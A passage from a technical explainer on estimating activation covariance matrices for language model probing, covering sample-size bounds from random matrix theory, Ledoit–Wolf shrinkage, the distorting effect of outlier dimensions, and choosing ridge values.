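For a model with 3,584 dimensions, Σ contains 6.4 million separate variances and covariances. Random matrix theory gives a rough idea of how many activations are enough. If δ is exact and the researcher estimates Σ from n independent activations in d dimensions, the cosine between the estimated and the true reading direction (after whitening with the true covariance) is about

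√(1 − d/n)

With 7,168 activations, twice the number of dimensions, it is 0.71. Reaching 0.95 takes about 36,000 activations. That many are practical to collect because every token of text supplies one, though neighbouring tokens resemble one another and so count for less than independent samples.

Estimating the covariance from more tokens helps only if they are representative of the vectors it will correct, so the safest sample uses the same token positions and types of text. A covariance estimated from general text may not match the variation at the last token of a chat prompt. Massive activations at first tokens can also distort the variances, as they do in standardising.

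When data are limited, researchers can use shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance Σ̂ with a simpler matrix:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − a)Σ̂ + a v̄ I

Here v̄ is the average variance per dimension and a is between 0 and 1. The Ledoit–Wolf estimator, a standard method, calculates a from the data. Unlike a fixed ridge of 0.001, this shrinkage adjusts to the scale of the activations, but an outlier can still distort it by inflating v̄. If one of 4,096 dimensions has a standard deviation of 500 and the rest have a standard deviation of 1, v̄ is about 62. With a = 0.1, the method adds 6.2 to every variance, which is large enough to obscure the differences among the ordinary dimensions. Standardising first and then shrinking the correlations avoids this problem.

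Another option is to avoid inverting the covariance. Contrastive projection uses the covariance only to choose which directions to keep, so it never magnifies an unmeasured direction a thousandfold. Xenos and colleagues still warn that their matrices can become ill-conditioned when a concept has very few examples.

Researchers who invert the covariance should try several ridge values, spaced by factors of ten, and choose the one whose direction best separates held-out texts. If outlier dimensions are the only concern, standardising may be enough, because the outliers mostly line up with single dimensions. Standardising requires only one variance per dimension, and 600 independent activations are enough to estimate each variance to within about 6% if the values are normally distributed.
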